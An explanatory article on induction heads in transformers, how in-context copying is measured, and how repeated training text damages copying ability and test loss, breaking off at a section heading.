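# Induction heads and in-context copying when a transformer overfits repeated text

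## How does a transformer copy text from its context?

Induction heads are components that let transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, copy text from their input. When a word or phrase comes up a second time, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, first described these heads in very small models. They remain a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses them as a case study for features, circuits and learning dynamics.

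In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), at the same company, found that induction heads are unusually easy to damage. They trained models on text in which a small part was repeated many times and the rest appeared once. The models' ability to copy suffered far more than their average prediction on new text. Repetition weakened the heads even though they are useful only where text repeats. Part of the explanation is that the heads use repetition inside a single input, while theரepetition that damaged them was across the training text.

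### Tokens, loss and overfitting

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Hernandez and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Common words usually take one token, and rarer ones take several. For example, the name "Dursley" splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". At each position the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next.

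Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gave the correct token probability *p*, the loss on that token is −ln *p* nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and an even guess over 50,304 tokens gives about 10.8. As a rough guide, Hernandez and colleagues put a model with 800 million weights at 2.0 nats per token and one with 400 million at 2.2. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 13.5% and 11% on the correct token, so this small difference in loss is equivalent to doubling the model's size.

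For most purposes, the most important figure is the test loss, which is the average loss on text that the developers kept out of training. A model can do well on its training text by memorising it, which means storing particular passages in its weights so that it can predict them without help from the context. Overfitting means fitting the training text in a way that makes predictions on new text worse. A model that memorised a much-quoted licence agreement without getting noticeably worse at anything else would not be overfitting.

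A model's test loss sometimes falls, rises as the model starts to overfit, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. It can appear as training time, model size or the number of times the model sees the same text increases. Hernandez and colleagues credit Belkin and colleagues with the first general demonstration, in 2018, for decision trees, random features and two-layer neural networks.

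### What an attention head does

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in its input. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. Most layers contain both multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, and attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Copying text from the context therefore requires attention heads.

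Elhage and colleagues divide the work of a head into two questions, where it looks and what it writes. To settle where it looks, the head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets, and the attention weights sum to one. To settle what it writes, the head takes a value from each position, averages the values by attention weight, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. If x_i is the vector at position *i*, and one leaves out a scaling constant, then

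A_ij = softmax over *j* of (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

output at *i* = W_O W_V Σ_j A_ij x_j

The matrices W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head attends to, and W_V and W_O determine what it writes. These two functions are separate, so for a given amount of attention, a position's contribution depends only on what is stored there, not on which token attended to it. This separation is an important part of why one-layer models make the errors they do.

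### The induction circuit, step by step

The most common sample text in the literature is the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, which contains many recurring names. Suppose the context contains "Mr Dursley" and, some sentences later, ends with "Mr Durs". The next token should be "ley", which a model with induction heads can predict as follows.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the position just before it and copies that earlier token's identity forward. The vector at the first "ley" now holds two things: the token "ley" itself, and a mark to the effect that "urs" came before it.
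2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, the second "urs". It forms its keys from the marks instead of from the tokens where the marks sit. The best match is the position whose mark reads "urs", which is the first "ley".
3. The head attends to that position and writes its content into the current one, in a form that raises the logit of "ley".

The trick is in the second step. An ordinary head that compared "urs" with earlier tokens would find the earlier "urs", which is of no use, because the model needs the token after it. With the keys shifted by one place, the same search lands on the right token. Elhage and colleagues write this as a term in the attention score. In simplified notation, with t_i for the token at position *i*, the head scores position *j* by

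t_iᵀ W t_(j−1)

where the matrix W gives a high value when both tokens are the same. The current token meets the *predecessor* of each candidate. Because the later head builds its keys out of the earlier head's output, they call the arrangement K-composition.

The circuit would already have acted twice on this name, promoting "D" at the second "Mr" and then "urs" at "D". Induction heads can reproduce long passages this way, one token at a time. When the current token had not occurred before, the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined attended to a special token at the start of the text and contributed nothing.

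The simplest induction head matches only the current token, which is unreliable because "Mr" may precede several names in the same chapter. Some models develop heads that match on a longer stretch of preceding text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, copies in another way, using a kind of pointer arithmetic. An early head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its *position*, and a later head adds one to that position and attends to the token there. This works only if the model stores positions in the vectors that later layers read, which the models in the paper's main experiments do not do.

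We can be fairly sure that the heads do this in small models. Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens three times in a row, and the heads attended to the tokens that the theory predicts. They later corrected a diagram of how strongly the two layers' heads interact because of a bug in their software, but the behaviour on random tokens does not depend on that calculation. More recently, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained a two-layer model with one head per layer to recall the label that went with an item earlier in its input. The vocabulary had only 32 tokens, so they could lay out the weights in full. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second attended to the token whose retrieved predecessor matched the query, and the final layer output that token.

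### A definition by behaviour

Reading a circuit off the weights is feasible in a model with two layers and no MLPs. In a large model it is much harder, and Olsson and colleagues therefore chose to define induction heads by what they do. They show the model a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. A head counts as an induction head if it has two properties on this input:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (or of the last few tokens).
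- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token to which it attends.

Both are matters of degree, so researchers score them. They use random tokens to rule out other explanations. A model might predict "ley" after "Durs" because it has read *Harry Potter* many times, but it could not have learned from ordinary text to predict token 31,007 after token 422.

The definition specifies what a head does on random tokens, but not how it does it or what else it does on real text. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass the test and also link words of the same meaning in English, French and German sentences. "Induction head" therefore refers to a behaviour. The simple circuit explains that behaviour well in small models, but applying the same explanation to large ones is a plausible extrapolation.

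### Why one layer is not enough

A standard one-layer transformer cannot run the induction circuit because, as Muşat and colleagues explain, the token to copy and the token that should trigger the copying initially share no information. The vector at the first "ley" encodes "ley", and perhaps its position, but nothing about "urs". A head must first copy information about "urs" to the first "ley". Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none can use another's output, and the matching has to happen in a later layer.

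Olsson and colleagues put this reasoning to a test. They built models in which each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a number learned separately for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. With this change, every head has the shifted key without an earlier layer having to compute it. One-layer models with this "smeared" key became much better at using their context, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and models with two or more layers improved in the same way earlier in training than usual. This is good evidence that the lack of a shifted key is what prevents the improvement in ordinary one-layer models.

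An unmodified one-layer model copies more crudely. Elhage and colleagues showed that such a model, without MLPs, reduces to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a large set of skip-trigrams. These are rules of the form [a] … [b] → [c], meaning that if *a* occurred earlier and the current token is *b*, the probability of *c* goes up. The head attends from *b* back to *a*, and this promotes *c*. In very many of these rules, *c* is *a* itself or a close variant, so the rule amounts to copying. In one model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying heads.

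Suppose the name "Potter" is split into "Pot" and "ter", and its plural into "Pot" and "ters". The text has mentioned Potter once, and the model has now reached "Pot" again. Training has left a link in the weights between "Pot" and endings that often follow it. Because of that link, the one-layer head attends to the earlier "ter" and makes "ter" more likely as the next token. Hernandez and colleagues write this pattern as [Pot][ter] … [Pot] → [ter], and also list the variant that ends in [ters]. The output looks the same as induction, but the one-layer head does not depend on whether "ter" came after "Pot" in this text. A "ter" from the end of another name would work just as well. The head also can't complete a pair of tokens that training has not linked, whereas an induction head can.

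Skip-trigrams also produce characteristic errors, because what a source token promotes does not depend on the token that attends to it. In effect, the model represents a function of three tokens as a product, f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c), so it cannot adjust each three-token combination separately. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head that raises the probability of both phrases must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Similarly, if an earlier "ter" promotes both "ter" and "ters", it promotes both each time "Pot" comes up, whether the sentence calls for "Potter" or "Potters". The rest of the model can partly correct these errors.

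Skip-trigrams slightly simplify how even a one-layer model works. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that attends strongly to one source attends less to the others. The skip-trigram rules therefore compete instead of simply adding up. This lets a one-layer model do somewhat more than a list of skip-trigrams could, but it does not give the model an induction head.

### The abrupt appearance of induction heads

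Induction heads are absent at the start of training and then form quickly. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and scored every head for prefix matching. They also measured each model's in-context learning, which is the use of information in the current context to predict better while the weights stay the same. As one measure of this, they subtracted the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. A larger difference means the model gains more from having read further.

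Before the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, the difference was below 0.15 nats. It reached roughly 0.4 nats by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training, with similar values in small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. One-layer models showed no such change, formed no induction heads, and never gained much from context.

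The change is large enough to show in the training loss curve, as what Olsson and colleagues call a bump. The name is slightly misleading, because the loss falls throughout, and for a short stretch it falls more steeply than before or after. The rise in the middle of double descent is a different phenomenon, in which the test loss gets worse. A loss curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so most new abilities leave no visible trace on it.

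I think individual tokens show what the models had learned better than any loss average does. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, predictions improved mostly where text repeats. After the change, once "The Dursleys" had appeared, a model was much better at predicting the final "leys" the next time. Some predictions got worse, such as the one at the first appearance of "Mrs Potter". Both earlier cases of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley", and the model now wrongly predicts "Dursley" again. A mechanism that copies whatever followed a token's last occurrence should make exactly this mistake.

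The evidence that induction heads *cause* the gain from context is strong for small models but inconclusive for large ones. When Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads from fully trained models without MLPs, they found that almost all of the gain came from the induction heads. They had no such removals for their largest models, and in some cases only 15 snapshots from the whole of training. As a rival explanation, they suggest that models may learn to combine layers in general at this point in training, and that induction heads are just one result. The smeared-key experiment is evidence against this explanation for small models, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine and still made the gain once it had the shifted key.

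### Two meanings of repetition

An induction head responds to in-context repetition, which means the same tokens recurring within one context window, the stretch of text the model can process at once. The window held 8,192 tokens in Hernandez and colleagues' models. When both occurrences of "Dursley" are in the window, a head can attend from the second to the first, and the model's weights do not change between them.

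Cross-sample repetition is the recurrence of the same text in different training examples. A model may process the same document twice, a billion tokens apart. By the second time, the first copy is outside the context window, so no head can attend to it. Anything the model retains from the first copy is in its weights, which training has since adjusted. Answering from associations stored in the weights is in-weights learning, which Muşat and colleagues contrast with in-context learning.

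Cross-sample repetition damaged the models' ability to copy. Hernandez and colleagues showed the models a small portion of the training text, the repeated subset, many times and the rest only once. The repeat count is the number of times the subset was shown. In a typical design, the repeated subset supplied a tenth of all training tokens, which could be 1% of the total shown 10 times or 0.01% shown 1,000 times. The researchers then tested the models on in-context repetition, with a single paragraph repeated many times inside one window.

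## How are copying ability and induction heads measured?

To show that repeated training text harms copying more than general prediction, Hernandez and colleagues needed a score for each ability and a common scale to compare them. Test loss and copying loss measure the predictions of a whole model. The prefix-matching score and the copying score, which other researchers report alongside it, each measure a single attention head. The in-context learning score measures how much a model benefits from a longer context.

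| Measure | Input | Quantity | Better copying means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Text kept out of training | Average loss per token | A lower value, indirectly |
| Copying loss | One paragraph, 11 times in a row | Average loss per token | A lower value |
| Prefix-matching score | Random tokens, then the same tokens again | A head's attention to the token that came next last time | A higher value |
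| Copying score | Random tokens | Share of a head's boost that goes to the token it attends to | A higher value |
| In-context learning score | Ordinary text | Loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500 | A higher value, indirectly |

Despite their similar names, copying loss measures how well a model reproduces a passage, while copying score describes what a single head writes.

### Test loss

The text that Hernandez and colleagues held back for the test loss contained none of the repeated subset. For a text of T tokens x_1 … x_T,

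test loss = −(1/T) Σ_t ln p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

Anything that helps a model predict text, including grammar, facts and copying, lowers test loss, so it summarizes the model's abilities well but is a poor measure of any one of them.

Test loss depends a good deal on copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) found that 31.7% of 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile complete a pair that already appeared earlier in the same context, so a simple induction head could predict them by copying. The Pile is a public text collection from which Hernandez and colleagues also took much of their data. A model that copies badly will therefore have a worse test loss too. Hernandez and colleagues compared copying loss with a test loss that includes copying, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is.

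Loss also differs from performance on tasks such as question answering. Hernandez and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test their models on such tasks, and they note that an overfitted model does not always do worse on them.

### The Harry Potter test

The copying loss is a model's average loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, 11 times in a row. The paragraph has 1,463 characters, so the whole input comes to about 16,000 characters. At a typical four characters per token that is some 4,000 tokens, which fits easily into the models' window. From the second copy onwards, a model can predict nearly everything by finding the previous copy and reading off the next token. In the first copy it can do so only for names and phrases that recur within the paragraph. If L_k is the average loss on the *k*th copy, then

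copying loss = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_11) / 11

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats on the first copy and 0.1 on each of the other ten. Its copying loss, the average over all eleven, is 4.0/11, or about 0.36. A second model predicts English equally well but can't copy, so its loss stays at 3.0 on every copy and its copying loss is 3.0. The measure clearly separates these two models. But a third model that has memorized the paragraph might have a loss of 0.1 on every copy, including the first. Its copying loss would be 0.1, the best of the three, even if it copied nothing.

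The separate values of L_k are better evidence about copying than their average, which hides this difference. Hernandez and colleagues plotted these values for some of their models. If a model copies, its loss starts high and drops once there is an earlier copy to read from. If it has memorised the passage, its loss starts low and stays low. If it can do neither, its loss starts high and stays high.

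The models quite likely already knew the test paragraph, the opening of *Harry Potter*. Books from the internet made up 32% of the dataset (128 billion of 400 billion tokens), and web pages often quote the passage. Hernandez and colleagues do not report searching the dataset for it. The problem is reduced because the models trained on repeated text and the control models, which saw only unique text, drew on the same dataset. If both kinds of model know the paragraph, that knowledge raises the score of the model damaged by repetition and narrows the gap between them. The problem is more serious if the control knows the paragraph and the damaged model has lost it, because the test would then count a loss of knowledge as a loss of copying. Comparing the two models on the first copy alone would help to tell these cases apart.

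Hernandez and colleagues checked whether the damaged models were struggling with long contexts rather than with copying itself. They repeated the test using only the first 125 characters of the passage, less than a tenth of the original. This addresses length but not contamination, since the shorter passage is the opening of the same famous paragraph.

Random tokens test copying more cleanly than natural text, where a model can predict some tokens from its general knowledge of the language. Şahin and colleagues gave their models 25 tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and had them predict the last one. They used 1,000 sequences of random tokens and 1,000 passages of natural text. One model had been trained under a rule that did little to encourage copying. Its accuracy on natural text still rose early in training, but it peaked at the same level as when the model was given each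 passage only once. The second copy evidently didn't help, and the model was predicting the last token from its general knowledge of English. Anyone who tested it only on natural text might have concluded that it had some ability to copy.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a similar test on random tokens, which they call associative recall. They report how often the model's top prediction is correct (accuracy) and the average rank of the correct token among the candidates. Accuracy is the coarser measure because it doesn't change when the correct token rises from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second.

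Copying in real text is often inexact, as when an earlier "Dursley" helps a model predict "Dursleys". Random token sequences contain no such cases, so a thorough study would use both random tokens and real text.

### Where a head looks

The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention, on repeated random tokens, to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. Write A_(m,n) for the attention that position *m* gives to position *n*. The input consists of *s* random tokens and then the same tokens again without the last:

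r_1 r_2 … r_s r_1 r_2 … r_(s−1)

The score, in the form that Şahin and colleagues take from a software library by Nanda and Bloom, is

prefix-matching score = (1/(s−1)) Σ A_(s+i, i+1), summed over i = 1 … s−1

Position s+i holds the second occurrence of r_i, and position i+1 holds the token that came after the first occurrence.

If s = 4, the input is r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4 r_1 r_2 r_3. From position 5, the second r_1, the head should attend to position 2, which holds r_2, the token that followed the first r_1. Likewise, it should attend from position 6 to position 3 and from position 7 to position 4. If its attention weights for these three pairs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its score is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.6.

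A head can score above zero by chance. If it spread its attention evenly over everything up to the current position, it would give the three right tokens 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7 of its attention, for a score of 0.17. With 25 tokens instead of four, the same head would score only about 0.03. Chance therefore matters most for models with very short context windows. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that a head needed a score of 0.72 to exceed chance at the 1% level with a four-token window, 0.35 with an eight-token window and 0.16 with a 16-token window.

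Researchers also differ in their recipes. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, four times in a row, and averaged each head's score over 10 such sequences. They left out the most common and the least common tokens, and put a start-of-text marker in front because some heads otherwise got misleadingly low scores. (Their description of the recipe has the head attend to tokens that "preceded" the earlier match. This must be a slip, since their definition requires the token that came after it.)

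With four copies, a token in the last copy has three earlier matches, and there is more than one way to score attention to them. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds up the attention to all the matches and averages over positions, so a perfect head scores 1. Averaging over every pair of matching positions would give the same head 0.5. Each token has one earlier match in the second copy, two in the third and three in the fourth, so at most three units of attention are divided among six pairs. Raw scores are therefore not directly comparable between papers, although they normally are within one paper.

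### What a head writes

The prefix-matching score doesn't measure copying, the other half of the definition of an induction head. A head might attend to the right token with a weight of 0.9 but contribute nothing useful to the prediction, or even make that token less likely.

To score copying, Olsson and colleagues feed the model 25 random tokens without any repetition. They take what the head adds to the vector at the current position and convert it directly into changes in the logits. Write ℓ_k for the change in the logit of the *k*th token in the sample, ℓ̄ for the average change, and *a* for the token that receives the head's attention. At the core of the score is the share

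max(0, ℓ_a − ℓ̄) / Σ_k max(0, ℓ_k − ℓ̄)

Tokens with a below-average change count as zero, so the share measures only what the head promotes. For example, if there are four tokens and the head changes their logits by 4, 2, 0 and −2 while attending to the first, the average change is 1, the amounts above average are 3 and 1, and the attended token's share is 3/4. The published versions differ here too. Olsson and colleagues rescale their ratio to run from −1 to 1, while Bansal and colleagues use each head's most-attended token and leave the result unscaled.

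This measure follows only the direct path from the head to the final logits, a limitation that Aoyama and colleagues point out for their own close variant of it. If a later layer uses the head's output to promote the right token, the measure doesn't count that contribution.

A head is a plausible induction head only if it has both a high copying score and a high prefix-matching score. The sample used for the copying score contains no repeated tokens, so any head that promotes the tokens it attends to will score high, wherever it attends. The copying heads of a one-layer model would score well, even though a one-layer model has no induction heads. Bansal and colleagues scored all 4,608 heads of OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters. A small number had high prefix-matching scores, and considerably more had high copying scores.

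Hernandez and colleagues compared models using the prefix-matching score alone, a shortcut that has some support. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, especially at the top of the range. Aoyama and colleagues found that attention and direct output were so closely correlated that they report mainly attention. Olsson and colleagues also showed that, in small models without MLPs, each score agrees well with a related quantity calculated from the weights.

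Those correlations come from models with ordinary training and may not hold in a model that has overfitted repeated text. A head in such a model might keep attending to the right token but stop promoting it, or the reverse. The measures can give different results under unusual conditions. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial sequences in which each token was independent of the one before, apart from repetitions they added. The prefix-matching score detected no induction heads, while other measures showed partial signs of them when repetition was frequent.

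### Many heads, one number

To compare two models, researchers have to reduce each model's head scores to one number. Aoyama and colleagues use the highest score, while Bansal and colleagues add up all the scores. This choice can change the result, and Hernandez and colleagues do not say in their text which method they used.

Suppose a model has four heads with prefix-matching scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and that after training on repeated text the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The maximum falls from 0.9 to 0.5, which looks like serious damage, but the mean stays at 0.25. Neither figure shows that prefix matching, once concentrated in one head, is now split evenly between two. The maximum can also miss real damage. If a model starts with two heads at 0.9 and the rest at 0, and loses one of the two, the maximum remains 0.9 while the mean halves.

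The mean is also hard to compare across models of different sizes, because larger models have more heads. One perfect head gives a mean of about 0.06 in Aoyama and colleagues' smallest model, which has 16 heads, but only 0.0002 in OPT-66B. The mean could therefore fall as models grow even if each had an equally good induction head, which would distort any comparison between a damaged model and healthy models of other sizes. The safest practice is to show each head's score individually, as Olsson and colleagues do for their small models. For their largest models, they plot a sample of 100 heads that favors high scorers.

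### The gain from a longer context

Olsson and colleagues formally define the in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, which makes a good score negative. Elsewhere in the same paper they take the difference the other way round, and Şahin and colleagues do so throughout:

in-context learning score = L_50 − L_500

This order is easier to read, and it is the convention from here on: a positive score means that context helps.

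Olsson and colleagues chose the 50th and 500th tokens somewhat arbitrarily. Their test texts were 512 tokens long, so the 500th token is near the end, and by the 50th a model has usually had enough text to identify the language and the type of document. They reached the same conclusions with other positions.

The score is a difference between two losses, so it doesn't measure how good the predictions are. A model with losses of 2.9 and 2.5 at the two positions scores 0.4, and so does a model with losses of 2.4 and 2.0, which predicts much better at both. If training on repeated text raised the loss by half a nat everywhere, the score would not change. Olsson and colleagues add that the mechanism behind the score may change even while the score stays steady. The loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, and it is probably harder to improve on a low loss by 0.4 nats than on a high one.

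The score also combines every use of context, from copying a name to picking up a writer's style, although Şahin and colleagues find that it mostly reflects copying. It is best to treat the score as a rough supplement to the copying loss, not as a test of a separate, more general ability.

### Converting scores into model sizes

A rise of 0.1 nats in test loss and a fall of 0.1 in prefix matching are in different units, and we can't judge from either figure alone whether the harm is large. Hernandez and colleagues therefore convert each score to an effective model size, which is the size of a model trained on unique text that would reach the same score. They trained control models of many sizes on unique text, fitted a curve of score against size, and looked up each damaged model's score on the curve. The model size multiplier is the effective size divided by the real size. A multiplier of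 0.5 means that the model performs like a model half as big trained on unique text, which they also call a 2x reduction.

For test loss they used a power law, a curve on which each doubling of size cuts the loss by the same percentage:

L(N) = c · N^(−b)

Their round figures of 2.0 nats at 800 million parameters and 2.2 at 400 million are enough to fix the curve:

b = ln(2.2/2.0) / ln 2 ≈ 0.14

Now suppose that an 800-million-parameter model trained on repeated text has a loss of 2.1. Its effective size is

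N = 800 million × (2.0/2.1)^(1/b) ≈ 560 million

and its multiplier is 560/800, or 0.7. The result is easy to interpret, since it says how much of the model's size the repetition has in effect wasted. It also magnifies small differences. A 5% rise in loss has become a 30% fall in effective size, because clean models have to grow a lot to lower their loss a little.

### How much can a flat curve exaggerate?

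The conversion from loss to multiplier depends on the slope of the control curve, which differs between measures. Suppose clean models have a copying loss of 0.36 nats at 800 million parameters and 0.38 at 400 million. These numbers are invented, but a shallow slope is plausible because quite small models can already copy. If repetition raises the larger model's copying loss by 0.02 nats, to 0.38, its multiplier is 0.5. The same rise in test loss, from 2.0 to 2.02, gives a multiplier of 0.93, which looks like a much smaller effect.

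The multiplier is a reasonable measure of how small a clean model would have to be to copy this poorly, which here is half the size. But a smaller multiplier for copying doesn't prove that repetition damaged copying more than everything else. Copying may depend so little on size in healthy models that even slight damage corresponds to a large drop in size. The raw losses are also needed to compare the damage.

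A shallow slope also magnifies noise. If the copying loss in this example varied randomly by 0.02 nats between training runs, an undamaged model's size could be estimated at anywhere from half to twice its real value. The same variation in test loss would change the estimate by only about 7%.

Hernandez and colleagues also used a different kind of curve for each measure. For test loss they used a power law, which fit well. For copying loss they interpolated between the control models, because the curve was fairly regular but they saw no obvious way to extend it. Interpolation requires few assumptions, but it can't be used for a model that copies worse than the smallest control. For prefix matching they fitted a straight line, which always gives an answer. That answer may not be sensible, because prefix-matching scores must stay between 0 and 1 and a sloped line eventually leaves that range.

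In one example, they rate a model with 1.5 million parameters as equivalent to one with 30,000 by overall performance, and to one with 2,000 by prefix matching. Their models spanned about three orders of magnitude, up to roughly a billion parameters, so both figures almost certainly come from extending the fits far below the smallest control. It's hard to say what a language model with 2,000 parameters would be, because with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens it would have far fewer parameters than tokens to predict, unless the count leaves out the weights that represent the tokens. The example does show that the model's prefix matching was very poor, but the ratio between 30,000 and 2,000 means little.

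They measured the damage at the repeat count that did the most harm, which could also bias the result. They tried only about six repeat counts per curve. If repetition had no effect and the six scores differed only by chance, the worst score would still be about 1.3 standard deviations worse than the average. With noise of 0.02 nats on the shallow curve above, that alone would produce a multiplier of about 0.4. But chance should affect each model size differently, so it is a weak explanation for a drop that recurs at several sizes and also appears in the raw losses.

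## What does repeated training text do to test loss?

Repeating a small part of the training text makes a language model worse at predicting new text, most of all when the number of repeats is intermediate. Showing the model a fairly large subset a few times, or a tiny subset thousands of times, does little harm. Hernandez and colleagues found that, between these extremes, repeats amounting to a tenth of the training tokens could make a model perform like one about half its size.

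### The design of the experiment

Every model in their main experiments trained on 100 billion tokens. With the share of repeats fixed at a tenth, a smaller subset meant more repeats:

| Size of the subset | Repeat count | Tokens from repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens (1% of the total) | 10 | 10 billion |
| 100 million tokens (0.1%) | 100 | 10 billion |
| 10 million tokens (0.01%) | 1,000 | 10 billion |

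The last column is the same in every row, so any difference between the rows comes from how concentrated the repetition is. But going from 100 to 1,000 repeats also cuts the amount of text to memorise by a factor of ten, so at a single share the experiment can't separate the effect of the repeat count from the effect of the subset's size.

The researchers also tried shares of 1%, 3%, 20%, 50% and 90%, at many model sizes. They picked the repeated subset at random from the full dataset, whereas developers who repeat text on purpose usually choose sources they consider better than average, such as Wikipedia. Hernandez and colleagues think their results would plausibly carry over to that case, but did not test it.

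### The size of the damage

When repeated text made up 10% of the training tokens, a model with 800 million parameters did worst at roughly 100 repeats of 0.1% of the data. Its test loss rose nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model trained on unique text. The paper's abstract gives a rounder figure of 400 million. By the approximate power law from the previous section, this is a rise from 2.0 nats to between 2.2 and 2.25.

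The model also saw less unique text than a control model, but this explains very little of the rise in test loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted a formula for how loss depends on model size and the amount of text. According to their formula, cutting the unique text from 100 billion tokens to 90 billion would add about 0.005 nats. Their runs used at most 6 billion unique tokens, so this is a rough estimate at best. But the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 40 to account for the damage, so the model would have done much better if the researchers had left the repeated text out.

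The damage grows steeply with the share of repeated data. At 3%, the worst repeat count reduced effective model size by at most a factor of 1.15. At 50%, the worst case for an 800-million-parameter model was a factor of 10, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.7 nats on the same rough power law. At 90%, Hernandez and colleagues report a factor of 73. Their results at 1% were too noisy to use, so the experiment doesn't show how small the share must be before repetition becomes harmless.

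### Double descent during training

The figures above are for fully trained models. With a 90% share and between 100 and 10,000 repeats, the 800-million-parameter models showed double descent, with test loss rising in the middle of training. With a 50% share, test loss no longer rose, but in the most affected models it stayed nearly flat for a long stretch of training.

Hernandez and colleagues regard the plateau as a milder form of the same phenomenon. The timing supports this view, since both peaks and plateaus came as the training loss on the repeated subset approached zero, meaning the model had memorised it. A simple explanation is that learning from unique text lowers the test loss while memorising the subset raises it. With only 10% unique text, the effect of memorising is larger for a while, and with 50% the two effects roughly cancel out.

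Developers can track the training loss on repeated text separately and treat a fall towards zero as a warning that test loss may be suffering. This can be a false alarm, because a model also reaches zero training loss on a tiny subset that it memorises easily, with little harm to test loss. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the subsets that harm test loss most are small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

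Models trained on Python code, half of it repeated, also did worst at intermediate repeat counts. The results were noisier than for English, perhaps because these models went through the whole Python dataset about twice anyway, and because programmers copy so much code from one another.

The damage also persisted when the researchers took models from the worst point of the curve and fine-tuned them on new, unrepeated Python code. The models soon forgot the repeated text, but they still did worse than models trained on Python from scratch, by a factor of 1.6 in effective size. The paper's discussion section gives this figure for a 90% share of repeats, but another passage gives it for 50%. Either way, an effect this large took far more repetition than a developer is likely to allow.

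### Which repeat counts hurt which models

In larger models, fewer repeats are enough to worsen test loss. When repeated text made up 10% of the training data and was repeated 122 times, models followed the normal scaling curve up to about 100 million parameters, and larger ones did worse than the curve predicts. With 1,220 repeats, the harm appeared in smaller models. Models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size trained without repeated text. At a billion parameters, that ratio rose to 0.8.

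Hernandez and colleagues summarise these results as a band of damage. For each model size, they estimated the lowest and highest repeat counts at which a model suffers at least half of the maximum damage. They measured this on a logarithmic scale, so if the worst multiplier is 0.5, the edges of the band are where it equals about 0.71. Both edges follow a power law,

E = k · N^α

where E is the repeat count (for epochs, or passes over the text) and N is the number of parameters. The lower edge has k = 4.2 × 10⁶ and α = −0.56, and the upper edge has k = 5.1 × 10⁷ and α = −0.50. For 800 million parameters,

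lower edge = 4.2 × 10⁶ × (8 × 10⁸)^(−0.56) ≈ 43 repeats

upper edge = 5.1 × 10⁷ × (8 × 10⁸)^(−0.50) ≈ 1,800 repeats

The exponents must be negative for the band to move to fewer repeats as models grow. With these values, the lower edge of the band is 2.0 repeats at 200 billion parameters, which matches the warning by Hernandez and colleagues that repeating data only twice could cause significant damage in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. At 122 repeats, the formula puts the start of the damage at about 126 million parameters, close to where the models left the normal curve.

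The band is wide, and its edges are uncertain because the researchers had to interpolate between only six repeat counts per curve. The trend was clean only after they averaged over five shares of repeated data. They claim that the band exists but not that they know its exact boundaries, which they expect to depend especially on regularisation.

The forecast for very large models also assumes the same 100 billion training tokens. That would be half a token per parameter for a model with 200 billion parameters, compared with 125 for the 800-million-parameter model. Developers train large models on far more text than that. Hernandez and colleagues expect the damage to be milder in practice, because longer training moves a model past the peak of the double descent.

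### A test with budgets that grow with the model

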